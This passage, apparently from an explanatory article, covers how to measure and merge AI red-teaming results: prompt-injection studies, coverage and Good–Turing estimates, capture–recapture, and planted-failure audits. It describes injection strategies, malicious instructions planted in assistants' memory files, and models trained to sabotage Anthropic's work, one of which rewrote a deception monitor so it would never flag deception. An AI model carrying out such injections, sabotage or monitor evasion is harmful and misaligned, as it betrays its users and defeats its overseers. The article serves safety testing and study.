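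Comparing techniques is harder, because two attacks can use the same trick without sharing any words. Models that convert text into numbers tend to group attacks by subject. When Damianakis and Psounis instructed one to represent how each attack was constructed instead, the results clearly improved, and its groups agreed with the taxonomy about halfway between chance and a perfect match. That is useful for sorting a large collection, but deleting findings on that basis would be risky. Even a perfect match by technique would put findings 5 and 6 together, although one costs the shop money and the other exposes a customer's address.

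The engineers who repair the agent need to know the underlying cause. They can look for it by applying a proposed fix and replaying every finding. Here, an approval check in the refund tool would stop findings 1 to 5. The fix has to be narrow, because switching off refunds would stop those five and any unrelated refund attack. The merged report should keep the individual findings under each weakness so that engineers can regroup them if they choose a different fix.

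### When a larger collection repeats itself

Unrecognised duplicates can also mislead developers who use the findings to train a defence, as an experiment reported in Zorz's article of 20 November 2026 suggests. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

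He and colleagues then used each collection to retrain the models to ignore injections. One method trained the model to imitate correct behaviour, and the other rewarded it for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. Finally, they tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks from AgentDojo. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack did best, with the number of tasks in brackets.

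| Model | Retraining method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reward | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but this evidence is limited. For Llama, both differences are only one or two tasks, and the two collections were nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections). Even the difference between 19 tasks and 11 is not statistically significant in a simple test that treats the tasks as independent. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend, since simple attacks had already succeeded on all of them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. Each percentage is for a single attack, so the combined success rate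 of all three attacks could be higher.

He et al. suspect that the two attackers kept reusing a few strategies, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both attackers have features meant to encourage variety, but these features vary the wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the attacker met its variety target by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

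To measure variety in strategy, He and colleagues had a language model explain how each successful injection diverted the agent, leaving out details of the task. They converted the explanations into vectors and searched for a small "dictionary" of basic strategies, d<sub>1</sub> to d<sub>K</sub>, that could approximately rebuild each explanation x:

x ≈ γ<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + γ<sub>K</sub>d<sub>K</sub>

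The search favours solutions in which most of the weights γ are zero, so each explanation uses only a few strategies. It allows more than one because an injection can combine several. For a new attack, the method selects the strategies with the largest weights, and a language model rates how completely they explain the attack. The rating becomes a score between 0 and 1.

If an attacker keeps finding new strategies, its dictionary should explain unfamiliar attacks increasingly well. RL-Hammer's score on one set of unfamiliar attacks levelled off near 0.20 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama. PISmith's score stopped improving, or fell, after the first two of nine measurements. These results support the suspicion that the attackers repeat strategies, although the scores depend on language models to describe and rate those strategies.

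PIPETTE, the system that He and colleagues built, gives the attacker an extra reward for new strategies:

extra reward = success × (1 − score)

Here success is 1 or 0, and the score measures how well the current dictionary explains the attack. A successful injection that only rewords a known strategy therefore earns almost no extra reward. PIPETTE updates the dictionary during training and keeps the old entries, so the attacker can't earn the reward again by reusing an earlier strategy. Its dictionary scored about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama on the same unfamiliar attacks.

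Attackers that kept adapting succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks against agents retrained with PIPETTE. PIPETTE also changes how the agent is retrained, so this figure alone doesn't show how much the varied attacks helped. A more direct test of the effect of duplicates would compare two copies of the same model, one retrained on a full collection and the other on that collection with duplicates removed.

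### Severity and combinations

A severity rating should reflect the worst verified consequence of a weakness and how easily an outsider could cause it. If the same missing check allows a $5 refund in one conversation and a $500 refund in another, the rating should be based on the $500 refund. The number of findings is a poor measure of severity, because twelve refund findings may only mean that the refund attacker repeated a trick that worked.

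Averages can hide severe failures. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. Anthropic's internal version of Petri tested the models, using about 700 instructions to produce about 2,100 transcripts. The scores and summaries of individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage correctly, but the average scores and the overall report revealed only one of the three saboteurs. A human auditor caught the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, and correctly classified all five models within two hours.

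A few bad transcripts barely change an average. If ten of 2,100 transcripts score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.04. In this test, even the harmless models misbehaved erratically, which probably hid the difference. Treutlein and colleagues note that the saboteurs would have stood out against Claude Sonnet 4.5 as released, which misbehaves much less. But they had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so a real saboteur could be harder to catch. A merged report should at least list the worst transcripts beside the averages, and somebody should read them, since a high score can also be a judging error.

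The last step is to look for weaknesses that are worse together. Suppose the shop's agent sometimes reveals another customer's order number, which seems minor, and also accepts an order number as proof of identity. An outsider could then get the number and use it to claim a refund on that customer's order.

The orchestrator can find such pairs by recording what each attack requires and what it gives the attacker, then matching the results of one to the requirements of another. This avoids testing every pair in both orders, which would take 20 tests for five weaknesses and 2,450 for fifty. A matching pair might still fail, for example if the agent reveals only the last four digits of the order number, so the orchestrator has to run the combined attack and verify it like any other. It also has to keep minor weaknesses until this step is finished, or it will discard the leak that makes the refund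 possible.

### Pooling whole investigations

Some attackers return an explanation of the target's behaviour instead of a single failed test case. In July 2025, Anthropic described an "investigator" agent that does this. It can talk to the target, search its training data and examine its internal workings. Anthropic tested it on a model with a hidden goal. The model had learned to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and had picked up 52 strange habits that reward models wrongly favoured.

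Four human teams had already taken the same test. After a period of open-ended investigation, Anthropic told them one of the 52 habits and asked them to explain its cause and list the model's other bad habits with the same cause. The investigator agent worked similarly. In one run, it guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it.

A single investigator solved the test 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Anthropic found that investigators tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, so it ran many of them in parallel and had an outer agent pool their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%.

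Pooling helps with fixation because different runs can get stuck on different ideas. One investigator might notice the bottled water and spend the rest of its time confirming it. Another might stop at a preference for chocolate in recipes, and a third at a reluctance to recommend seeing a doctor. Each report would be true but incomplete, and an agent that starts by reading all three can look for what the habits have in common. This approach suits the hidden-goal test because the correct answer is the common cause of many separate habits. Pooling would help much less if every investigator fixed on the same habit.

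Boyer (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, reading-group notes on Anthropic's work, says the outer agent began with ten randomly chosen reports. If each report has a 13% chance of being right, ten will contain 1.3 correct answers on average, so a majority vote would almost always reject the correct one. At least one of the ten would be right 75% of the time (1 − 0.87<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.75). If Boyer's account is accurate, the outer agent probably overlooked or rejected the correct answer in many of its attempts. Boyer also says each investigation took three to eight hours, so the outer agent's 42% success rate reflects far more work than the 13%, and the comparison doesn't show whether one much longer investigation would have done as well.

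A second agent, which Anthropic calls the breadth-first red-teaming agent, holds hundreds of conversations with the target in parallel to look for any worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten behaviours that Anthropic had planted in test models. According to Boyer, it ran 255 instructions twice, producing 510 conversations, and a filter kept the 60 most worrying. The filter removes 88% of the reading, but a person still has to read the rest and decide which behaviours are real. Anthropic had planted some of the behaviours in the target's system instructions, and the agent used those instructions to find them, which made the test easier.

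A third agent writes tests that measure how often a model shows a given behaviour. Its tests distinguished models with a planted behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs, though it struggled with a few subtle or rare behaviours. An orchestrator could use an agent like this after the merge to measure how common a verified failure is.

Anthropic used the hidden-goal test both to develop the investigator and to evaluate it, and cautions that the scores may not be representative, despite precautions against overfitting. It also notes that planted behaviours may differ from the ones real models develop. And a tool that helps the agents may not help human auditors, because the agents sometimes struggled with things a human wouldn't, such as keeping track of a long investigation.

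Later work by Anthropic researchers found that investigators can have the right evidence and still miss the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a different investigator on 56 models with planted behaviours, all trained not to confess to them. The investigator succeeded about 37% of the time using ordinary conversation and more than half the time with the best tools. Some tools produced misleading signs of misbehaviour, which the investigator then pursued. At other times, it saw the planted behaviour but dismissed it as incidental. It could also submit up to ten candidate behaviours per run, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Ten runs could therefore give an outer agent up to 100 candidates to test, most of them wrong.

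## How to measure what was found and what was missed

Attack success rate doesn't measure how many different weaknesses a red team found, because 1,000 successful attacks could all exploit the same one. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents find vulnerabilities in mobile apps, reports 77 test configurations in which an agent triggered a vulnerability. Those 77 successes involved 19 of the 24 vulnerabilities on the reference list, and the agents missed the other five.

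The success rate is also a poor guide to failures in ordinary use, because attackers pick inputs that are likely to work. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding an input that triggers a failure doesn't establish how often the model fails.

### Types, cells and balance

Suppose a tester sorts N verified findings into K possible types, and n<sub>k</sub> of them belong to type k, which is a share of p<sub>k</sub> = n<sub>k</sub>/N. The tester can then calculate:

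distinct types = the number of types with n<sub>k</sub> ≥ 1

share of cells reached = cells with at least one verified finding / all cells on the list

entropy = −(p<sub>1</sub> ln p<sub>1</sub> + … + p<sub>K</sub> ln p<sub>K</sub>) / ln K

A type with no findings adds nothing to the entropy. The result is 0 if all the findings are of one type and 1 if they are spread evenly over all K types. The table compares four red teams, each with 1,000 verified findings, using a list of ten types where each type is one cell.

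| Findings | Distinct types | Share of cells reached | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of one type | 1 | 10% | 0 |
| 200 of each of five types | 5 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 991 of one type, 1 of each of the others | 10 | 100% | 0.03 |
| 100 of each type | 10 | 100% | 1 |

A shop that only wants a list of its weaknesses would be as happy with the 991 repeats as with the even spread. The low entropy matters more to a developer who needs varied examples for training, or who wants to know whether the attackers wasted their budget. Entropy can also make a narrow search look broad. If the second team counted only the five types it found, K would be 5 and its entropy would rise to 1.

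None of these measures distinguishes a cell that withstood 100 attacks from one that nobody attacked, so a report also needs the share of cells tested and the number of attempts in each.

### What ASPIRE and AutoRedClaw measured

*ASPIRE*, published in October 2026, describes a system that looks for prompt injections in an agent by mapping the routes from outside content to the agent's actions. In each of eight rounds, an "explore" attacker proposes tests of new routes and an "exploit" attacker builds on promising ones. ASPIRE counts each unique combination of consequence, injection method and injection location, such as a mailbox or a calendar, as one vulnerability. Together, the attackers found 96 vulnerabilities and had a success rate of 52.4%, both higher than either attacker achieved alone.

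The attacks covered the ways into an agent much better than the damage an attacker could do once inside. Injections worked from all 27 places tested and through 60 of the 61 tools that read outside content, and the paper bases its claim of near-complete coverage on these figures. But the attackers misused only 52 of the 90 tools that can change something, such as by sending money or deleting a file. On AgentDyn, the harder of the two benchmarks, they misused 27 of 63.

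Findings can also cover every value on each axis and still miss combinations of values. ASPIRE found 96 vulnerabilities across 43 consequences and 6 methods. Those consequences and methods form 258 pairs, so the vulnerabilities can cover at most 37% of them, though some pairs may be impossible.

ASPIRE's entropy figures show how varied the discovered harms were, which its success rates don't measure. The entropy over consequences was 0.90 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacking model and 0.59 with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose findings were concentrated on fewer kinds of harm. However, Flash-Lite had the higher success rate on AgentDyn, at 42.3% against 37.8%.

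The two measures also rank defences differently. Of three defences tested, PI-Guard reduced the success rate most on both benchmarks, but MELON left fewer distinct vulnerabilities (78, compared with 84 under PI-Guard and 96 with no defence). The gap between 78 and 84 is small enough that another run might reverse it.

In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured coverage on a fixed grid. Their system tests assistants such as OpenClaw, which keep instructions, memories and reusable skills in files from one session to the next. "Inject" tests try to plant a malicious instruction in those files, and "trigger" tests start with the instruction already there and check whether the assistant acts on it. The grid crosses nine kinds of risk with twelve strategies, giving 108 cells for inject tests and another 108 for trigger tests.

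Without guidance, the model that writes the tests tends to repeat a few familiar pairings. AutoRedClaw therefore counts the samples in each cell and regularly gives the model a list of the cells with few samples and of the scenarios and phrasings to avoid. Within the first 500 successful attacks, it had reached more than 95 cells in the trigger stage (88%) and more than 65 in the inject stage (60%). A cell counts as reached after one success, so these figures don't measure how thoroughly the system searched each cell.

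### Why scores from different tests don't compare

The 88% from AutoRedClaw and the 58% of action tools from ASPIRE are shares of different lists. Even for a single set of findings, the percentage depends on how finely the tester divides the list. If 24 findings fall into 8 of 10 broad types, coverage is 80%. If the tester splits each type into ten subtypes, the same findings can cover at most 24 of the 100 subtypes, or 24%.

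Success rates depend just as heavily on the choice of test cases. In AutoRedClaw's comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed at most 1% of the cases in AgentDojo, but 64.7% and 62.0% of the inject cases in RedClaw-Bench, which Li, Hu and colleagues assembled from their own results. They conclude that AgentDojo is out of date. But AutoRedClaw keeps a case only after the attack has worked in a trial run, which partly explains the high success rates on RedClaw-Bench.

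*ASPIRE* has a similar problem in its comparison with other attackers. On AgentDojo, it reports success rates of at most 0.7% for three rival attackers and 52.4% for its own system, all against the same target model. The rivals had to attack while the agent carried out a fixed user request, whereas ASPIRE could also write the harmless request that led the agent to the injection. The gap therefore reflects both ASPIRE's better search and this extra freedom.

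Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and the measurements are valid. They found well-known studies that fail the first condition. In one, a method that varies a model's sampling settings scored 89% and a rival scored 31%. The first figure counted a request as a success if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the second allowed only one response. With 392 tries, a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

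To show how much repetition can achieve, Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B with no attack method. At a high randomness setting, with 50 tries per request, 83% of the requests succeeded. The best of 17 published attack methods scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries, although with a different judge. A team of specialists that makes 50 attempts per case needs to beat this kind of baseline before anyone credits its methods for the results.

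The second condition fails when the judge makes different mistakes on different targets. If a is the true success rate, the judge will on average report

measured rate = (share of real failures it flags) × a + (share of safe replies it flags) × (1 − a)

A judge can be equally accurate on two targets that fail equally often and still make one look clearly safer. If both targets fail half the time and the judge flags 90% of real failures and 30% of safe replies from the first, the measured attack success rate will be 60%. If it flags 76% and 16% from the second, the measured rate will be 46%, although the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The same problem arises when comparing specialists within one test, because a judge that reads payment records will make fewer mistakes about refunds than one that has to decide whether a reply exposes private information.

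Test cases can be invalid too. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities and found only one that clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Their argument applies to rates used as measurements, so a red team can still use one odd success to prove that a failure exists.

### Discovery curves

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct failure types found against the budget spent. If each attempt has a chance q<sub>k</sub> of exposing type k, the expected number of types after n attempts is

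S(n) = the sum, over all types k, of 1 − (1 − q<sub>k</sub>)<sup>n</sup>

Attackers usually find common types early and rare ones late, so the curve of distinct types found rises steeply and then flattens. If a target has five types that each appear in 5% of attempts and a sixth that appears in 0.1%, the expected number of types found is about 5.1 after 100 attempts and 5.3 after 300. The curve looks flat, but after 300 attempts there is still a 74% chance that no attacker has found the sixth type.

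A plateau is good evidence that the same attackers, working in the same way, will find little more for a modest increase in budget, but weak evidence that the target has no other failures. Böhme (2018) makes this point in *STADS* about fuzzers, which test software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. A fuzzer's curve flattens at the total that this fuzzer could find in this program with unlimited time, which excludes any behaviour its inputs can never trigger.

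The curve can also start rising again. In one of Böhme's tests, a fuzzer called AFL had run 70.5% of a program's statements after ten minutes. Extrapolating the curve gave 71.7% for the fifteenth minute, but AFL reached 83.3%. AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so one lucky input can give it access to a whole region of the program. An attacker that gets past a login page could cause the same kind of jump.

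### Good–Turing: the chance of something new

Böhme's main proposal was to treat failures as ecologists treat species. After catching many insects in a forest, an ecologist can estimate how many species are still missing from the number caught only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is

chance that the next finding is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of findings

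If a red team has 50 findings and two types have appeared only once, the chance that the next finding will be a new type is about 2/50, or 4%. Any of the 50 could have arrived last, and it would have been new only if no other finding shared its type, which is true of two of them. If the 50 findings took 1,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt will expose a new type is about 2/1,000, or 0.2%.

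Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on an image-decoding library and counted each path through the code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would find a new path. After 24 hours, the estimate was below 1 in a million. AFL's display made new paths seem more likely at 24 hours than at 12, because the latest new path was 31 seconds old instead of 18 minutes old.

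A single estimate can still be too low. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters with them. The estimated chance of encountering an undiscovered bug averaged 29.3%, slightly above the true average of 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of runs.

Good–Turing also gives no number of missing types, since a 4% chance could come from one type or from hundreds of very rare ones. Another formula, Chao1, estimates the total from the types seen once (f<sub>1</sub>) and twice (f<sub>2</sub>). For a large sample,

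total types ≈ types seen + f<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> / (2f<sub>2</sub>)

After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, with 447 seen once and 70 seen twice, so Chao's estimate of the total was about 6,370. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 5,200. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and was finding very few new ones, so the first estimate was probably too high and the second was certainly too low. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) calls Chao's method a lower bound, and testers should be especially careful about using it to declare a search complete.

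The results also depend on how the tester groups findings into types. When the six shop findings from the discussion of duplicates are grouped by exact text, four are one of a kind, so Good–Turing gives a 67% chance that the next finding will be a new type. When they are grouped by underlying cause, only one is, and the chance drops to 17%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) found the same effect on a larger scale when it grouped text by shared words. At the finest setting, nearly every item was its own type, and the estimate stayed close to 100% however much text it processed.

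The method can help even when attackers have found no failures. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the chance of seeing any new behaviour is then an upper limit on the chance of exposing an error. For example, a tester could count how often the shop's agent uses each sequence of tools. If 12 sequences have appeared exactly once in 400 safe attempts, the next attempt has about a 3% chance of producing a new sequence. The chance of a failure is then at most about 3%, provided every failure would involve a new sequence. A refund sent to the wrong person through the usual tools would break this assumption.

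### Deciding when to stop

A tester who recalculates the estimate after every attempt, and stops as soon as it looks low, will sometimes stop because of a lucky streak. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this with an imaginary betting game. To check whether the chance of a new failure type is still at least u, a gambler starts with $1 and multiplies her money after each attempt by

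1 + λ(u − z)

where z is 1 if the attempt exposed a new type and 0 if it didn't, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of her bet. As long as the chance is at least u, she can't expect to make a profit, so she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If she does reach it, the tester can conclude that the chance has probably dropped below u. With u = 5% and the largest bet, she needs 62 attempts in a row without a new type, because 1.05<sup>62</sup> is just over 20. One new type would cost her 95% of her money. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, so that the rush of new types early in a test does not delay the result too much.

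Li, Hays and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, using 538 categories of failure. With a complete set of failure labels, it needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new type of failure was below 10%. That is many sessions for a fairly weak guarantee, although the actual chance was only a little below 10% by then.

The guarantee requires test cases drawn from real use, or from another source whose difference from real use is known exactly. Red-team test cases meet neither requirement, because attackers choose cases that are likely to cause trouble and adapt as they learn. Good–Turing at best estimates what the same attackers would find next. The method also ignores severity, so a very rare failure that empties the shop's bank account counts the same as a rude reply. It assumes sessions are separate, and Li, Hays and colleagues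 leave to future work the case of groups of agents that influence one another.

### Capture–recapture: estimating the total from overlap

Ecologists also estimate animal populations by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With two attackers, the formula is

total failures ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

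Suppose one attacker finds 30 failures and another finds 20, with 10 in common. The first attacker found half of the second's failures, so it probably found half of all the failures. The estimated total is therefore 30 × 20 / 10 = 60. Together the attackers found 30 + 20 − 10 = 40, which leaves about 20 that neither found.

This works if the attackers search independently, all the failures are about equally easy to find, the target stays the same and the tester recognises every duplicate. Breaking any one of these can greatly change the result:

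| Situation | Found by first, second, both | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 30, 20, 10 | 60 | 60 |
| The second attacker copies five of the first one's discoveries | 30, 20, 15 | 40 | 60 |
| Neither attacker can detect another 40 failures | 30, 20, 10 | 60 | 100 |
| The tester overlooks five duplicates | 30, 20, 5 | 120 | 60 |
| The attackers have separate assignments | 30, 20, 0 | None | 60 |

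The last row is a serious problem for specialists. A refund attacker and an injection attacker may have no findings in common only because the orchestrator sent them to different places, and the formula then divides by zero. To use this method, the orchestrator has to give at least two attackers the same assignment.

Differences in difficulty can make the estimate too low even when attackers don't communicate. Suppose a target has 40 easy failures, each of which an attacker finds 70% of the time, and 60 hard ones that it finds 5% of the time. Two independent attackers will each find about 31 failures and share nearly 20, almost all of them easy. The estimate from this overlap is 49, less than half the true total of 100.

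Software engineers have used capture–recapture for years to decide when to stop inspecting a document. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies the method to bug reports from crowds of testers and describes versions that account for differences in bug difficulty, tester skill or both. These versions help with the last example, but they can't reveal a failure that no tester can find.

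A mild link between samples is enough to cause an error. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) simulated three samples in which being caught in the first raised the chance of being caught in the second from 50% to 60%. The samples caught 87.5% of the population, but the method estimated that they had caught 95.4%, which put the missing share at less than 5% when it was 12.5%.

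The link between AI attackers is often much stronger. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs found in repeated runs of a coding agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna with a list of bugs that humans had found. For the median bug type, the runs overlapped with one another 6.3 times as much as with the human list. Switching models would not have solved this, because a different model found 87% of the human-listed bugs that all nine Luna runs had found, but only 5% of those that every run had missed.

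Applying the capture–recapture formula to two Luna runs would give an estimated total for that median type about 6.3 times smaller than applying it to one run and the human list. Both estimates could be wrong, since humans and agents may each favour bugs that the other tends to miss. Still, a human tester is a more useful second sample than another copy of the same agent.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) shows how shared blind spots limit the benefit of adding agents. The top four of eight agents each found about three-quarters of a set of known vulnerabilities. If their misses were independent, three such agents would together find 98%, but the top three found only about 90%. All eight together found only one more vulnerability than the top four, so the search would look finished on a discovery curve even though 23 vulnerabilities remained unfound.

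### Planted failures as ground truth

The code-review researchers knew about those 23 because they had a list of correct answers. A red team usually has no such list, but it can make one by planting failures in a copy of the target. If the attackers find 7 of 10 planted failures, as Anthropic's breadth-first agent did, a first estimate of their detection rate for failures like these is 70%. If they also find 21 natural failures, there may be about 30 natural failures in total. But ten is a small sample, and finding seven is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The calculation also assumes that natural failures are as easy to find as planted ones.

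The blind audit by Treutlein and colleagues shows how much care it can take to plant flaws for a test. An auditor had to pick out three saboteurs from five models, all based on a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with inside knowledge of Anthropic. To make a saboteur, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic's work and recorded its responses to real requests from inside the company. They then deleted the instructions and the private reasoning and trained the saboteur on what was left. Two saboteurs were trained on responses from a model told to be subtle, and one of these was also trained on invented documents that gave it a motive. The third was trained on responses from a model told to do as much damage as possible. One of the two harmless models had extra training on documents about Claude's principles.

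The auditor, who did the same job in Anthropic's real audits, was more than 97% confident that each of the three saboteurs was trying to sabotage the company. He put the chance below 50% for each harmless model. Some of the evidence was blatant. When asked to fix a crashing program that monitors AI models for deception, one saboteur changed it so that it would never detect deception.

Random guessing would classify all five models correctly only about 3% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But it is weak evidence of how often such an audit would work, because an auditor who catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The audit also missed some evidence. When given the start of a sentence about its next deployment, one saboteur completed it with a plan to insert vulnerabilities, but nobody tried this during the audit.

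The planted sabotage resembled a natural failure in some ways. It appeared mainly in Anthropic's own work, so the attackers had to create the right kind of situation to see it. The two subtler saboteurs also rarely produced obvious sabotage in coding work from outside Anthropic, where it appeared in under 1% of sampled responses.

In other ways the planted sabotage was probably easier to find. It spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to see it. The training method may also have made the models unusually likely to reveal their goal in their private reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide, or to behave well when they suspected a test. A model that made only small errors that could pass for honest mistakes would be much harder to catch, and the researchers have not seen their automated auditors investigate such patterns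 effectively.

The auditor also knew that some of the models might be saboteurs, whereas a red team looking for unknown failures doesn't know what to look for. A tester can make planted failures more realistic by varying how rare and visible they are, and by having someone outside the red team choose them. Real vulnerabilities, like those in *MobileCybench*, don't have to be planted, but a list of them contains only failures that somebody has already found.

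## How specialists compare with one attacker

A team of specialists may find more than a single attacker simply because it made more attempts. To learn whether specialising helps, a tester has to compare the team with other ways of using the same number of attempts.

### Three baselines

The three specialists attacking the online shop made 300 attempts between them. The testers could instead give all 300 to one generalist in a single long run. OpenAI ran one of its tests of GPT-Red this way. In that test, the attacker worked through ten tasks in sequence, carried lessons from one attempt to the next and chose which task to attack next. However, during a long run the attacker may fill up its context or get stuck on an early idea.

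The testers could also run three copies of the generalist, each with 100 attempts and no access to the others' notes, and merge the findings as they would for specialists. The copies can run in parallel, so they take no longer than the specialists. A third option is to give one agent all the specialists' instructions, documents and tools, and let it decide which to use.

| Baseline | What it shares with the specialists | What a win for the specialists would suggest |
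|---|---|---|
| One long run | Model and budget | Separate contexts or better instructions help |
| Repeated runs of one generalist | Model, budget and number of attackers | Different assignments or better instructions help |
| One agent with every technique | Model, budget, instructions, documents and tools | Dividing the techniques among attackers helps |

Only the last baseline separates the effect of dividing the work from the effect of preparing the attackers better. All three need the same judge and the same rule for verifying findings. Each arrangement also needs several trials, because one lucky run can reverse the ranking.

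### What counts as an equal budget

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) defines a red-teaming budget as at most S strategies with at most T turns each, and measures

P(the attacker succeeds in strategy s at turn t, for some s ≤ S and t ≤ T)

With six strategies of five turns each, the attacker can send at most 30 messages. An orchestrator could give three specialists two strategies each and stay within the same limits.

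Comparing attackers by number of attempts is fair only if each attempt uses about the same amount of compute. In the *AutoPI* experiments, PIMiner, the single attacker from *Agent Against Agent*, used about 14 seconds of GPU time per attempt because it wrote around ten thousand tokens each time, while AutoPI used 0.6 seconds. With equal compute, PIMiner therefore got 32 attempts per scenario and AutoPI's full sweep got 529. Another rival, Climbing the Hill, got 41 attempts after an estimated 78 GPU-hours of training. A comparison that involves trained specialists should count their training compute too, although a tester who reuses them can spread it over many tests.

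*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources to record: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent samples, and calls to tools or outside checkers. Two systems will rarely match on all six, so the testers choose in advance which ones must match. They can claim a gain for the team only if the baseline used at least as much of those resources as the team did. They can rule out a gain over the best single-agent method by finding a baseline that used no more than the team and did at least as well. If the shop's specialists and orchestrator together used the equivalent of 330 attempts, beating a generalist with 300 would prove little. But if a generalist matched them with 200, the testers could conclude that the team had no advantage in that test.

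*COHORT* (2026) suggests that much of a specialist team's lead over a single agent could disappear at equal cost, although its agents defend networks instead of attacking them. The single agent's fixes worked 10.7% of the time and cost $0.09 each, while those from a team with specialised roles and a critic worked 46.7% of the time and cost $0.47 each. Within ten attempts, which would cost about $0.90, the single agent produced at least one working fix in 78% of runs. The same money would pay for about two attempts by the team, which would have a 72% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. This comparison is rough, because some attacks are harder to fix than others and attempts on the same attack are unlikely to be independent.

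### One agent with many techniques

A single agent with a good list of techniques can cover more of them than several attackers that choose their own. Against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, the full sweep in *AutoPI* succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques in its taxonomy. Three rival attackers succeeded with 22, 21 and 21 techniques individually, and with 28 combined. One of them, Climbing the Hill, broke about twice as many scenarios as the sweep, but over 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority.

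Nobody had told the three rivals to use different techniques, so they were not a team of specialists. AutoPI also had the advantage of searching the same taxonomy that its developers used to measure coverage. When the developers compared 98 successes from each attacker, the sweep's lead over PIMiner shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4.

Dreadnode, a security company, gave one agent a much larger collection, with more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 ways of scoring the reply. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* describes a test in which the agent attacked Meta's Llama Scout. The agent chose three attack methods and five transforms, one of which left the prompt unchanged. It pursued 68 goals, such as getting the target to write ransomware or a biased job description. In about three hours, it carried out 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials.

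The paper reports an attack success rate of 85%, from 573 findings in 674 attacks. But the same table lists only 401 full successes, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. It also lists 152 low-severity findings. Since 401 + 20 + 152 = 573, the 85% appears to include 152 replies that are also counted as refusals. Without them, the rate would be 62.5%, or 59.5% for full successes alone. The rates for the three attack methods are 96%, 100% and 100%, which can't average to 85%, so those rates probably count goals instead of attacks.

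Dreadnode did not run any of the baselines. The agent made about 114 trials per goal. Plain repeats had succeeded on 83% of requests to an older Llama model with fewer than half as many attempts. Attacks without a transform reportedly succeeded 80% of the time, so the larger collection may have added little. The same model served as attacker and judge, which makes the scores less reliable. Help Net Security says that a high success rate against a mid-size model from April 2025 is a poor guide to current frontier systems. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of the agent's developers, told the outlet that nobody had formally compared it with human experts. He said skilled people were still better at finding new chains of exploits and at social engineering that depends heavily on context.

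The test therefore shows that one agent can use several techniques quickly with little help, but not whether specialists would have found more in the same 7,727 trials.

### When dividing the attempts pays

Suppose a target has m types of failure and the budget is n attempts. Each attempt by a generalist can expose any of the types, each with chance p. The number of types that the generalist should expect to find is

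m × [1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>]

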